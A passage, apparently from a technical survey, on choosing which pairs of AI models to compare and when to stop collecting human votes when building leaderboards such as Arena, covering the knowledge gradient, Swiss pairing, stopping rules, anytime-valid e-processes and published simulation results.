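| Max–min allocation | about 5,700 | about 10,300 |
| Smallest Wald statistic | about 5,750 | about 11,050 |
| Expected information gain | about 10,800 | about 11,050 |
| Uniform sampling | about 11,050 | about 11,050 |

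**Knowledge gradient.** In *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016) object that information gain isn't tied to a clear goal for the ranking. They start with a fixed budget of votes and try to maximize the expected share of pairs in the right order when the budget runs out. An evaluator could in principle find the best policy by working backwards from the last vote, but the number of possible vote records grows too quickly for this to be practical.

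The rule considers only the effect of the next vote. For each pair, it calculates how much one more vote would raise the expected share of correctly ordered pairs, averaged over the vote's two possible outcomes, and it picks the pair with the largest increase. An extended version also chooses which worker to ask, since some workers are more reliable than others.

Looking even one step ahead is hard to do exactly. The posterior has no convenient formula, and finding the ranking with the fewest expected errors is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. After each vote, Chen, Jiao and Lin replace the posterior with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for positive numbers that add up to 1, with the same average for every score and the same total of the expected squared scores as the posterior. The update then has an explicit formula with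 one parameter per item, and sorting the items by parameter gives the best ranking. Speed matters because paid workers may leave if they have to wait for the next pair.

Looking only one vote ahead works less well after many votes. In the earlier example, A has won 60 of 100 votes against B. One more vote would slightly raise or lower the probability that A is better, but A would stay ahead either way. Averaged over the two outcomes, the probability doesn't change, so the rule gives the vote no value. Once no single vote can change the ranking, an exact knowledge gradient is zero for every pair, and any differences between pairs under the Dirichlet approximation come from approximation error. The rule therefore suits small budgets, where single votes often change the order, better than a contest between two close models that needs thousands of votes.

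**Swiss-style pairing.** Chess tournaments often use the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar results so far. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) applies it to the answers people compare when companies train chatbots. In each round, the method pairs every answer with the one closest to it in running score, then updates all the scores. This requires little more than sorting.

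Swiss pairing avoids lopsided comparisons, but it gives every model the same number of votes, so any one pair among K models can receive at most 2/K of the total. If only one pair is close, Swiss pairing needs at least K/2 times as many votes as concentrating on that pair. With 20 models, that is at least ten times as many, and uniform sampling needs up to 19 times as many votes as Swiss pairing. Tournaments that forbid repeat pairings spread the votes across even more pairs.

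Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also propose a variant that pairs items by w(1 − w), a simple stand-in for information gain that peaks when both items are equally likely to win. This lets items with different records meet and drops pairs with a predictable outcome. However, w(1 − w) doesn't depend on how many votes a pair already has, so two nearly equal models get almost the highest possible value whether the pair has ten votes or 100,000.

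### Choosing pairs for a top group

To find only the top k models, Goldberger and Rudi (ICML, July 2026) build their allocation of comparisons around boundary pairs, in which one model is in the top k and the other is not. With n models, there are k(n − k) boundary pairs. For the top 5 of 20 models, that is 75 of the 190 possible pairs.

One way to choose pairs is to treat the problem as a game. One player divides the votes among all the pairs, and an adversary then picks the two models on opposite sides of the cut that those votes leave easiest to misorder. The best allocation makes the adversary's pair as hard to misorder as possible. Pairs on the same side of the cut can still receive votes if they provide useful indirect evidence.

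If the gaps in the three-model example are reversed, so that A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.1, ranking all three models still takes about 5,700 votes. Finding only the best model takes about 350 for the same required evidence, because the order of B and C no longer matters. About 16% of those votes should still go to B–C, because knowing how B and C compare lets votes on A–B help place A above C, and votes on A–C help place A above B.

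Chen and colleagues' method solves the max–min problem again for every vote. Goldberger and Rudi instead learn the allocation as votes come in, refitting the scores after each vote and making one small update to both players' strategies. As in mirror descent, the update multiplies a pair's share by an exponential factor that depends on how useful its votes look. Approaching the solution gradually loses little, because the early scores are too uncertain for an exact solution to help much.

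They also replace the random draw with C-tracking, which adds up the votes each pair should have received under the successive allocations and picks the pair furthest behind its total. No pair's count can then differ from its target by more than the number of pairs minus one. To keep exploring, they mix each allocation with uniform sampling. With their recommended setting, the uniform part makes up 10% of the target at the thousandth vote and 1% at the millionth. Because the past votes determine the next pair, C-tracking doesn't provide the selection probabilities that evaluators need for inverse-probability weighting.

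Their method also works when voters say how much better one answer is, provided that a suitable probability model describes those ratings.

Elimination is an alternative for finding a top group. Goldberger and Rudi describe one such algorithm, SEEKS, which chooses a reference model close to place k and compares the others with it. It accepts clearly better models into the top group, drops clearly worse ones, and repeats the process with the rest. Each round needs only simple comparisons with the reference model. But the algorithm stops comparing a model once it has been accepted or dropped, even when new comparisons with that model would provide indirect evidence about those still in doubt.

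### Many models and many voters at once

With hundreds of models, calculating the next pair can take longer than a voter will wait. In Goldberger and Rudi's game, each boundary pair needs its own search for the hardest rival, which takes on the order of n² operations for n models. For the top 10 of Arena's 427 models, there are 4,170 boundary pairs, so a full update would take on the order of 760 million operations per vote. Goldberger and Rudi instead pick one boundary pair at random and search only for its hardest rival, which cuts this to about 180,000. The resulting update is correct on average but noisy, so the adversary's strategy also has to keep a record of which pairs have recently been hardest to settle. Checking whether to stop still involves every boundary pair, so they suggest doing it only occasionally for large problems.

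Calculating information gain exactly has a similar problem, because it requires a new posterior for both outcomes of every possible pair. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) reduces this work by approximating the posterior quickly and calculating the gain only for selected pairs. The paper also comes with code that runs on graphics processors.

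Choosing pairs is also harder when many people vote at once. Zhao and Jun note that large labelling projects usually collect judgements in batches, although most of the theory assumes one at a time. A rule that always picks a single best pair, such as the one with the smallest Wald statistic, would show the same pair to everyone in a batch of 50. Drawing pairs at random from an allocation avoids this. With shares of 96%, 2% and 2%, 50 independent draws give about 48 votes to A–B and one to each of the other pairs. The last draw uses scores that are 49 votes out of date, which hardly matters if the ranking needs 5,700 votes.

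Another solution is to choose a batch of different pairs at once. Mikhailiuk and colleagues treat each pair as a link whose length is one divided by its expected information gain. They then choose the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of K − 1 links with the shortest total length that connects all K models.

*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (Webb and Picinali, 2025) proposes Sort-MST, a version for listening tests that needs less computation. It builds the tree from differences in Elo scores to pair items with similar scores. Since the scores lie on a line, the tree with the smallest differences links each item to its neighbours in the current ranking, and each neighbouring pair gets 1/(K − 1) of the votes. By the small-gap formula, a single close pair gains exactly as much evidence from this as from uniform sampling, so the method can save votes only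 by skipping lopsided pairs. To do better on a single close pair, an evaluator has to let that pair appear several times in the same batch.

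## When to stop

A good choice of pairs saves votes only if voting also ends soon after the order is clear. In a Bayesian design, the posterior gives a natural stopping point. After every vote, the evaluator calculates how many pairs the ranking can still be expected to misorder, and stops when that number is no higher than c, the penalty for one vote:

stop when Σ over pairs of min{ P(i better than j), P(j better than i) } ≤ c

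The evaluator ranks the more probable winner of each pair higher, so each pair adds the smaller of its two posterior probabilities to the expected ranking error. Chen and colleagues call this stopping time T3 and base it on a 1962 result by Schwarz about tests that decide between two ranges of values. As with Wald's test, no single vote after this point could reduce the expected error by more than the penalty for collecting it.

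The same argument doesn't show that voting should continue until then. At c = 0.001, settling a pair that splits 55 to 45 adds about 1.38 to the penalty, while choosing the winner by coin toss adds 0.5. T3 keeps collecting votes because it compares the remaining error with the penalty for one vote, even though removing that error may take thousands of votes.

### Two rules that a computer can check

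T3 is hard to calculate because the posterior probability for each pair depends on all the scores at once. Chen and colleagues replace it with a ratio of likelihoods. If the current fit puts i above j, they approximate the probability that j is really better by

(highest likelihood of any scores with j at or above i) / (highest likelihood of any scores)

The same approximation underlies the Bayesian information criterion, a common tool for choosing between statistical models. Let Lᵢⱼ be the negative logarithm of this ratio, which is the evidence for the pair's current order. The two computable rules are then

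T1: stop when Σ exp(−Lᵢⱼ) ≤ exp(−h)

T2: stop when the smallest Lᵢⱼ ≥ h

where the stopping threshold is h = |log c| + |log c|^(1−α), and α is a constant between 0 and 1. When voting stops, both rules rank the models by their fitted scores. Deciding each pair separately, as T3 does, could in principle put A above B, B above C and C above A.

T1 adds up the doubt about all the pairs, while T2 checks only the least certain one. Suppose 20 models are ranked and each of the 19 neighbouring pairs has evidence of exactly 6.9. T2 with a threshold of 6.9 would stop. T1's sum would be about 0.019, 19 times the corresponding limit of 0.001, so each pair would need about 2.9 more units of evidence before T1 stopped.

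### One stopping decision

Suppose A has won 560 of 1,000 votes against B, and B has won 240 of 400 against C. Nobody has compared A with C. With c = 0.001, should voting stop?

The evidence that A is above B is 560 × ln(1.12) + 440 × ln(0.88), or about 7.2. The same calculation gives 8.1 for B above C and 14.7 for A above C. The last figure is higher because any rival hypothesis that ties A with C must conflict with the votes between A and B, between B and C, or both.

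The table compares five versions of the stopping rule. The last column assumes that the win rates and the split of votes between the pairs stay the same. For T3, the prior treats all win rates for A over B, and for B over C, as equally likely.

| Rule | Value after 1,400 votes | Value needed to stop | Votes when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3, exact posterior | 0.0001 | 0.001 or less | about 1,000 |
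| T2 with h = \|log c\| | 7.2 | 6.9 or more | about 1,340 |
| T1 with h = \|log c\| | 0.00105 | 0.001 or less | about 1,410 |
| T2 with α = ½ | 7.2 | 9.5 or more | about 1,850 |
| T1 with α = ½ | 0.00105 | 0.00007 or less | about 1,900 |

Two of the five rules have already stopped, one is about to, and the other two need several hundred more votes. All five have the same theoretical motivation, and the differences between them become negligible as c approaches zero, but at a realistic c those differences nearly double the number of votes required.

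Part of the difference comes from the likelihood approximation, which gives a 0.0007 chance that B is better than A, about ten times the posterior probability. That factor of ten equals 2.3 units of evidence, a third of the 6.9 that c = 0.001 requires.

The rest comes from the second term of h, which Chen and colleagues include for their proof. T1 and T2 use the wrong-order scores that fit the votes best, which makes a wrong order look better than it should. The proof allows for this with a factor that grows like |log c|^(3(K−1)), where K is the number of models. For three models at c = 0.001, that factor is about 109,000, while the extra term with α = ½ offsets a factor of only 14. The proof therefore gives little information about error rates at this c, and an evaluator would have to check them by simulation.

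### Near-ties keep the voting open

The optimality theorem excludes ties and near-ties, but leaderboards have many of them. Among the top ten models on Arena's November leaderboard, two of the nine gaps between neighbours round to zero and three are one Elo point. Determining which of two models is better when they are one point apart takes about 1.7 million votes that compare them directly.

A single such pair can delay the whole ranking, since T1 and T2 both require every pair to be resolved. The max–min allocation then gives nearly all new votes to that pair, where they are least useful.

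If two models are exactly equal, T2 will almost never stop in practice. With a threshold of 6.9, it has about a 2% chance of stopping within ten million votes, according to a standard approximation for random walks. For a 50% chance of stopping, the number of votes needed would have roughly 200 digits. If the rule did stop, the order it reported would be meaningless.

Arena's rank spreads, the ranges of ranks each model could hold, show how much of a published ranking is still uncertain. In an undated snapshot of one of Arena's leaderboards, the first model has 1,544 ± 19 points from 1,022 votes and could rank anywhere from 1 to 13. The fourth model has 24,033 votes and a margin of ±5 points, yet it could rank anywhere from 1 to 10. The first two models are one point apart, so no realistic number of votes would settle which one leads.

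More votes help less when many models have similar scores. On Arena's larger text leaderboard, the ninth model has 62,675 votes and a margin of 4 points, but it could rank anywhere from 4th to 20th. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) also found that many apparent rank differences in human votes were not statistically distinguishable. Rankings also varied substantially with the type of prompt, so two models that tie overall may be better at different things.

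### Stopping without a full order

An evaluator can avoid the endless wait by asking for less than a full ranking. Several methods do this, and each gives up something different.

An **indifference margin** is a gap too small to matter. The evaluator stops collecting votes on a pair once they rule out a lead larger than the margin for the lower-ranked model. With a margin of 10 Elo points and c = 0.001, two equal models need about 16,700 votes instead of an unlimited number. If the higher-ranked model's true lead is 10 points, about 4,200 votes are enough. The published order may be wrong, but only for pairs where the better model would win no more than 51.4% of votes.

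In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank one model above another only if it leads by more than a margin τ. If neither model does, the pair remains "unresolved". This prevents trivial leads from affecting the ranking, but a pair with a true gap smaller than τ will usually stay unresolved however much data the evaluator collects, so the evaluator still needs a separate reason to stop.

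**Tied groups** leave the order within each group undecided. They are hard to define because A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) defines tiers by counting steps. A model in tier 3 has a chain of two models above it, each statistically certified as better than the next one down, so its true rank must be third or worse. But two models in the same tier need not be equal, and tier 1 includes every model not yet shown to be worse than another, including new models with hardly any data.

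Identifying only the **top k** leaves the models inside and outside that group unordered. This saves few votes if the boundary falls among near-ties, as it would for a top eight on Arena's November leaderboard, where the sixth to tenth models are all within 3 points of each other. An evaluator who picks k after seeing the scores needs a guarantee that covers every possible k at once, which Khosravi and Huo's method provides for benchmark scores.

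A **vote cap** limits the number of votes but leaves some pairs undecided. The cost function can be used to set the cap. Resolving a pair that is currently a coin toss reduces the cost function by at most 0.5, so at c = 0.001 it is never worth more than 500 votes, unless those votes also help with other pairs. If a pair reaches the cap undecided, the evaluator should publish it as unresolved, because the fitted scores will still show one model ahead.

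### Why constant checking causes errors

All these remedies require the evaluator to look at the results while votes are still coming in, which ordinary confidence intervals don't account for. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the evaluator fixes the number of votes in advance and calculates the interval once. Every additional check is another chance to be wrong, and an evaluator who stops when one model seems to be ahead tends to stop when chance has produced a lead.

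If two models are equally good, an evaluator who calculates a 95% interval after every vote has about a 50% chance of seeing a false winner within the first 1,000 votes. If voting continues indefinitely, a false winner is certain to appear. Armitage and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in 1969.

Khosravi and Huo measured how repeated checks affect the error rate for whole rankings by simulating six equally accurate models on 2,000 test items. They used ordinary methods that should make a false statement about the ranks in at most 5% of runs. With one planned check, the error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%, depending on the statistical test. With 200 evenly spaced checks, they were 30% and 51%.

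The same methods made errors less often when the models were not exactly tied. With accuracy gaps of 0.004 between models, they made errors in 4.6% and 11.7% of runs. Repeated checking is therefore riskiest when models are nearly tied, which is also when evaluators keep checking.

At c = 0.001, T1 and T2 require a lead of at least about 3.7 standard errors before stopping, compared with 1.96 for a 95% interval. This makes false stops rare, but neither rule lets an evaluator choose an error rate that is guaranteed to hold at every check.

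### When a posterior survives checking

In principle, a Bayesian posterior remains valid under any stopping rule based on the votes, because it already accounts for everything that influenced the decision to stop. If the true scores come from the prior and the votes follow the assumed statistical model, then A is the better model in 98% of the cases where voting stops with a posterior probability of 98% for A.

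The probability that one model is better than another depends on the prior. Suppose voting stops with A ahead by 531 votes to 469. If every win rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is better is about 97.5%. If the evaluator instead knows that the two models are exactly one Elo point apart, but not which one leads, the same votes give only 59%. On a crowded leaderboard, the second prior is much closer to the truth for neighbouring models. Using the first prior there matters more when the evaluator checks constantly and can stop at any time, because temporary leads of this size then appear far more often.

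A wrong vote model does similar damage, for example when the same few people cast many of the votes.

### Guarantees that hold at every check

Anytime-valid methods control the error rate at every check without needing a prior. Most use an *e-process*, which works like a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair or unfavourable if the claim under test is false.

To test whether A is better than B, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets 20% of her money on A before every vote. A vote for A multiplies her wealth by 1.2, and a vote for B multiplies it by 0.8. If A is no better than B, her wealth can't grow on average, and Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance that it *ever* reaches $20 to 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every vote and declare A better if the gambler's wealth reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive.

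The factors 1.2 and 0.8 are the likelihood ratios for a 60% win rate against a 50% one. If A wins 60% of votes, the gambler's log wealth grows by an average of 0.020 per vote, so she needs about 150 votes to reach $20. If she bet 10% of her wealth each time, she would need about 200 votes. If she bet 50%, she would gradually lose her money even though A is better. Since nobody knows the right bet in advance, Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers, who bet between 3% and 50%.

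The betting test doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, and the evaluator can use past votes in any way to choose the next pair. But if A is no better than B, the chance of a vote for A must be at most 50%, whatever the earlier votes were. Correlated votes can violate this condition.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to human choices between two models' answers. Its method, SERPANT, tests every pair of models and limits the chance of making even one false claim, however often the results are checked. It chooses further comparisons with a tournament-like rule and can also identify the top k models.

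Testing more pairs requires more evidence for each one. Khosravi and Huo describe SERPANT as dividing the permitted error rate equally among all M(M − 1) possible claims that one of M models beats another. For a total error rate of 5%, the evidence required for each claim is then ln(20 × M(M − 1)), which is 8.9 for 20 models and 15.1 for Arena's 427. Ranking 21 times as many models therefore requires only about 70% more evidence per pair.

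SERPANT combines results from different pairs only after the tests, using A above B and B above C to infer that A is above C. Chen and colleagues' evidence measure also counts indirect votes while a pair is still in doubt. SERPANT therefore depends less on the vote model but may need more votes.

**Benchmark scores.** Other anytime-valid leaderboard methods from 2026 use scores on automatically graded test items, and their results don't carry over directly to human votes. Khosravi and Huo's method starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties, which means 13 orderings for three models and 545,835 for eight. After each item, it eliminates the orderings that the scores contradict strongly enough and reports only what is true in all the remaining ones. It has faster versions for larger leaderboards.

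In the simulation with six tied models and 200 checks, this method made an error in 1.6% of runs. Given the same evidence, it certifies at least as many comparisons as dividing the error rate equally would. However, it requires every model still under evaluation to answer each item, which rules out pairwise votes. The set of models must also be fixed in advance, which is awkward for leaderboards that regularly add models.

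Khosravi and Huo also tested the method on real benchmark results for 395 language models. Deciding whether each model was in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, because most models were far from the boundary. For the 20 highest-scoring models alone, it took 31% of their full evaluation. Near-ties also limited how many pairs of models the method could order. Halfway through the evaluation, it had certified half of the true pairwise orders among the top 20 on MMLU, but only 2% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

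Gao and colleagues rank models by their average score over repeated runs of a fixed benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 9 of 20 single runs ranked ten models differently from the 20-run average. All the reversals involved three closely matched models. Their method certified the order of 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, using 67% fewer runs than the strongest competing method.

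Gao and colleagues also warn that methods designed for a stream of independent items can falsely certify a lead. This can happen when each model is better on different items, or when several scores come from the same conversation.

Two other papers estimate the score of a single model. Zhou, Ye and colleagues, in *CELEUS*, use e-processes because an ordinary 95% confidence interval may contain the true score less than 95% of the time when an evaluator keeps updating it and uses it to decide when to stop. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use synthetic data to compare several rules for choosing the next test item. Uniform sampling sometimes did better than the adaptive rules, so adaptive selection may not help even when the stopping rule is valid.

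None of these guarantees keeps a ranking current: a result that was settled correctly can expire when the voters or their questions change.

### A threshold for the top k

Goldberger and Rudi offer a method that also uses indirect votes. If the vote model is right, the probability that the method returns the wrong top group is guaranteed to be at most δ, which the evaluator chooses. The method requires a limit on the size of the scores but no prior over them.

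The stopping rule resembles T2 but checks only the boundary pairs. For each of these pairs, it compares the highest likelihood of any scores with the highest likelihood of scores that reverse the pair. Voting stops when the smallest log-likelihood difference reaches

β = ln(1/δ) + (λ/2)·‖θ̂‖² + ½·ln det(I + (σ²/λ)·L)

Here λ is a positive constant, unrelated to the allocation of votes, and ‖θ̂‖² is the sum of the squared fitted scores, which are centred on zero. L is a matrix that records how often each pair has met, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is ¼ for the Bradley–Terry model. The first term reflects the chosen error rate. The other two are needed because none of the scores are known and the stopping rule is checked after every vote.

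These two terms can dominate the threshold. For 100 models with equal gaps of 0.1 and a million votes spread evenly over all the pairs, the threshold is about 580 even with the most favourable λ. Only 4.6 of that comes from δ = 0.01, so reducing δ to 0.0001 would add less than 1%. The asymptotic theory assumes instead that ln(1/δ) dominates.

Goldberger and Rudi tested the method with simulated votes at δ = 0.01, averaging the number of votes over 100 runs. In some tests they looked for the top five models and varied the total number of models. In others they looked for the top k of 100 models and varied k. They compared their method with two versions of the elimination method SEEKS and with Heckel and colleagues' Active Ranking algorithm.

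Every method returned the correct top group in every run. A hundred runs without a mistake are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, so the simulations alone can't confirm the 1% guarantee. That guarantee comes from the proof, which assumes the vote model is right.

The number of votes needed depended on how the scores were spread. When Goldberger and Rudi drew the scores at random from a fixed range, their method needed fewer votes than the others. When they spaced the scores equally, adding models widened the range, which raised the threshold. Their method then needed more votes, while SEEKS needed no more than before.

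Goldberger and Rudi also ran a version that knew the best allocation from the start but used the same stopping rule. The adaptive method performed similarly, but in some cases even the informed version needed more votes than the older methods. The loss therefore came from the stopping threshold, and better pair selection could not have recovered much of it. They call the threshold at moderate δ the main weakness of their algorithm. With a small enough δ, their method needed fewer votes than the others on the equally spaced scores.

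The threshold was also loose in a third test, in which the votes followed no set of underlying scores, although the method stayed competitive.

### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

An evaluator can also stop when the estimates are precise, even if they don't determine a ranking. *Knowing When to Stop* (ICML, 2026) applies this approach to benchmark items, using a hierarchical Bayesian model that lets results on some items inform the estimates for others. Evaluators often test every item the same number of times, even after the answer is clear. This method keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

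In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned repetitions of each, early stopping cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% across nine settings. The overall conclusions matched those of the full evaluation.

This evidence comes from repeated benchmark trials, and early stopping would probably save a much smaller share of human votes. When a model solves an easy problem every time, further attempts soon become redundant, but votes between two closely matched models are nearly as hard to predict after the thousandth vote as after the first.

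One advantage of a precision target for votes is that it can always be reached. Estimating a win rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 votes even if the models are exactly equal. Checking the interval as votes arrive also does little harm when the win rate is near 50%, because the interval's width then depends almost entirely on the number of votes. Checking early is riskier for a benchmark score near 100%. If a model answers its first 20 questions correctly, the results show no variation, so a simple interval can shrink to zero width long before the score is known.

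## How many votes adaptive designs save in tests

In published tests, adaptive designs saved between 5% and 86% of the votes. The range is wide partly because the tests use different measures of success. Some measure the precision of the scores, some measure how well the scores correlate with the true ones, and only a few count the pairs ranked in the wrong order. In most of the tests, the votes came from a probability model rather than from people.

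### Simulated votes on three and four items

Chen and colleagues first tested whether the total penalty for votes and errors approaches the theoretical minimum. They simulated votes on three items with scores at least 0.4 apart (70 Elo points) and built this minimum gap into the design. They lowered c in steps from 2^(−5), about 0.03, to 2^(−75). The ratio of the average penalty to the theoretical minimum stayed above 1 but fell towards it with both stopping rules, T1 and T2. This agrees with the theorem, though most of these values of c are far from practical. Even at the second largest, 2^(−15), one misordered pair adds as much to the penalty as 32,768 votes.

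Chen and colleagues' second simulation compared the accuracy of different designs for a given number of votes. It used three items and then four, with gaps of at least 0.2 in the four-item case, and the designs were no longer given the minimum gap. The two rival methods stopped after a fixed number of votes. One picked pairs at random, and the other picked the pair with the smallest Wald statistic. For the same average number of votes, Chen and colleagues' designs misordered substantially fewer pairs than either rival, and the Wald rule did significantly better than random choice. They plotted these results but didn't calculate a percentage saving.

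Part of this advantage comes from stopping early. The scores changed from run to run, so the closest two of the four items could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 apart. A direct vote gives about 66 times as much evidence at a gap of 2 as at a gap of 0.2. A design that stops early can use fewer votes in easy runs and more in hard ones, while a fixed-length design uses the same number in both. Only the difference between the Wald rule and random choice is due to pair choice alone. The simulation didn't include random pairs with early stopping, which would have shown how much pair choice and early stopping each contributed.

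### Pair choice and early stopping can save equally much

With only two models, there is only one pair to compare, so any saving must come from stopping early. Suppose an evaluator knows that one of the models wins 60% of the votes, but not which one. If the evaluator fixes the number of votes in advance and picks the majority winner, about 130 votes are needed for a 1% chance of error. Stopping as soon as one model is 12 votes ahead takes about 59 votes on average, 55% fewer, with a 0.8% chance of error.

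Stopping early also helps when some rankings are harder than others. Suppose half of an evaluator's three-model rankings have gaps of 0.1 and 0.5, and the other half have two gaps of 0.5. An evaluator who fixes the number of votes in advance has to plan for the harder kind every time. The table shows the average number of votes per ranking at c = 0.001. These averages are calculated with the formula for small gaps and ignore lucky or unlucky runs of votes.

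| Choice of pairs | Fixed number of votes | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | about 11,050 | about 5,750 |
| Max–min allocation | about 5,700 | about 3,050 |

Choosing pairs well and stopping early each save about 48% of the votes when used alone. Together they save 72%, reducing the total from 11,050 votes to 3,050. A test that compared only these two totals would not show that stopping early saved as much as choosing pairs well. Stopping early would save less if all the rankings were equally hard.

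### Arena's rule and its test

The rule that Chiang and colleagues published for Arena in 2024 chooses pairs but has no stopping condition. It sets the chance of picking a pair in proportion to

√(Σ/n) − √(Σ/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes on the pair so far and Σ measures how much the results vary. The difference shows how much one more vote should narrow the confidence interval for the pair's win rate. If two pairs are equally variable, but one has 100 votes and the other has 400, the first is eight times as likely to come next. The formula doesn't ask whether the interval already excludes a tie, so a pair with a clear winner can keep receiving votes.

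Chiang and colleagues compared the rule with random sampling on simulated votes, which they generated from Bradley–Terry scores fitted to 213,576 real votes.

| Target | Votes with random sampling | Votes with the adaptive rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 35% |
| Scores to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

In the first result, random sampling needed 54% more votes than the adaptive rule. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) incorrectly cites this as a 54% reduction.

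The saving is probably larger for win rates because Chiang and colleagues designed the rule to estimate them. They estimate each pair's win rate from that pair's votes alone. With an ordinary confidence interval, a pair with a 90% win rate needs 36% as many votes as a pair with a 50% win rate to reach the same precision. If half of all pairs had each win rate, giving every pair just enough votes would save 32% compared with giving them all the same number.

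Scores offer less room for improvement because every vote involving a model helps to estimate its score, whichever model it is paired with. Fifty models have 1,225 pairwise win rates but only 49 independent score gaps. Random sampling already gives each model about the same number of votes, so moving votes between pairs changes little. The rule also calculates each pair's uncertainty from that pair's votes alone, so it doesn't account for cases where votes on other pairs have already settled the scores.

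Neither target is a correct ranking. A precision of 0.3 is about 52 Elo points, almost the whole spread of the first 50 models in Arena's undated text snapshot, so the 35% saving doesn't mean that Arena could rank its models with a third fewer votes. An adaptive design built to find the right order could save more than 5%, because it can concentrate votes on the few pairs still in doubt.

The 2024 test may not describe how Arena chooses pairs in 2026, because Arena's exact formula doesn't seem to be public. Arena does still sample unevenly. Its published policy is to favour new and leading models, and Moondra and colleagues found that some pairs appear more often than others in its data.

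### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report the 86% saving, the largest. They simulated votes on 100 items and measured how well the estimated scores correlated with the true ones. Their Swiss-style method, which pairs items by approximate information gain, needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with a Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to do better. Elsewhere in the paper they suggest their method used only about 550 comparisons, so the exact saving is uncertain.

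The two methods also calculated scores differently, but this probably doesn't explain the saving, because running Elo scores did worse than a Bradley–Terry fit with random pairs and few votes. The Swiss method's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from its pairing.

The items were much easier to tell apart than the leading models on Arena. Their scores had a standard deviation of 200 Elo points, so two randomly chosen items were about 226 points apart on average. Random sampling therefore wasted many votes on unevenly matched pairs.

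A high correlation also doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking. Comparing all 4,950 pairs once gave a correlation of about 0.96. If the errors follow a bell curve, a ranking with that correlation still has about 450 pairs in the wrong order. Getting those pairs right would take many more votes, and the 86% figure doesn't measure how many of those extra votes an adaptive design would save.

Webb and Picinali measured ranking accuracy in simulated listening tests with 8, 16 and 32 sounds. They compared six methods, including random pairing, and randomly reversed between 10% and 40% of the judgements. Each method could use up to 15 times as many comparisons as there were pairs, or 7,440 for 32 sounds. Their own method, Sort-MST, which compares neighbours in the current ranking, consistently produced the most accurate rankings. Hybrid-MST, a Bayesian method based on information gain, tended to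 give the most reliable scores.

Using past results to choose pairs didn't always beat random sampling. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs, and sometimes did worse. When judgements were very noisy, simple sorting methods could beat Hybrid-MST. Webb and Picinali suggest that noisy results may have made its predictions of information gain inaccurate.

Sort-MST probably did well because the gaps between the sounds were large. Their scores were about 1.7 apart on average, while the usual noise in a comparison was about 0.5. Apart from the deliberately reversed judgements, most random pairs had an almost certain winner, and Sort-MST gained by skipping them. Webb and Picinali gave every method the same number of comparisons and used no stopping rule, so their results only compare how the methods choose pairs. They did not calculate a percentage saving in votes.

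Ratings of individual items can supplement pairwise votes. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) combined comparisons with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in a simulated search for the best few of 10 to 160 items. A rating used one unit of the budget and a comparison used two or three. The budget was four units per item, so with 160 items it allowed at most 213 comparisons at three units each. The error was the difference in total quality between the selected items and the true best ones.

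Their method mostly used ratings at first to find promising items, then moved to comparing items near the boundary of the top group. Ratings alone produced 1.3 to 15.9 times as much error as this mixture. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. Raising the cost of a comparison from two units to three increased the error by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture.

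These prices are assumptions and may not hold for every task. The art raters mentioned earlier took about half as long to make a comparison as to give a direct rating. If comparisons are that quick, an evaluator has less reason to start with ratings.

Goldberger and Rudi also compared their method with a knowledge-gradient rule that fell back on their method whenever no single judgement could change the top group. The rule's error was still larger than their method's in 23 of 24 settings, by up to 281%. They fixed the budget and measured the error, so their results show the benefit of choosing evaluations well but not how many votes an evaluator could save.

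### Tests with human votes

No published test seems to have assigned some live voters to an adaptive design and others to uniform sampling and compared how many votes each method needed to rank AI models. The closest tests either use old votes or have no control group.

*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) tested an adaptive design with a stopping rule on logged votes from three Arena datasets. It reports that the design needed substantially fewer votes than uniform sampling. The design looked for the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats at everything. If one model is best at coding and another at mathematics, both are on the frontier. In one dataset, the design found three frontier models judged on coding, mathematics and instruction-following.

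The design compares each undecided model with randomly chosen opponents. Once the evidence shows whether a model belongs on the frontier, the design stops collecting votes to assess it, though the model can still appear as an opponent. Pair choice and early stopping both save votes, but the method never has to order the models on the frontier, so it can finish while a full ranking would still be undecided.

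The number of votes can still be high even when the percentage saving is large. In a comparison of 20 models on three skills with a 5% error rate, one model might trail another by 10 percentage points on every skill, measured by average win rate against all opponents. Ruling out the weaker model would then take about 24,000 votes per skill under the method's default settings, according to its sample-size formula.

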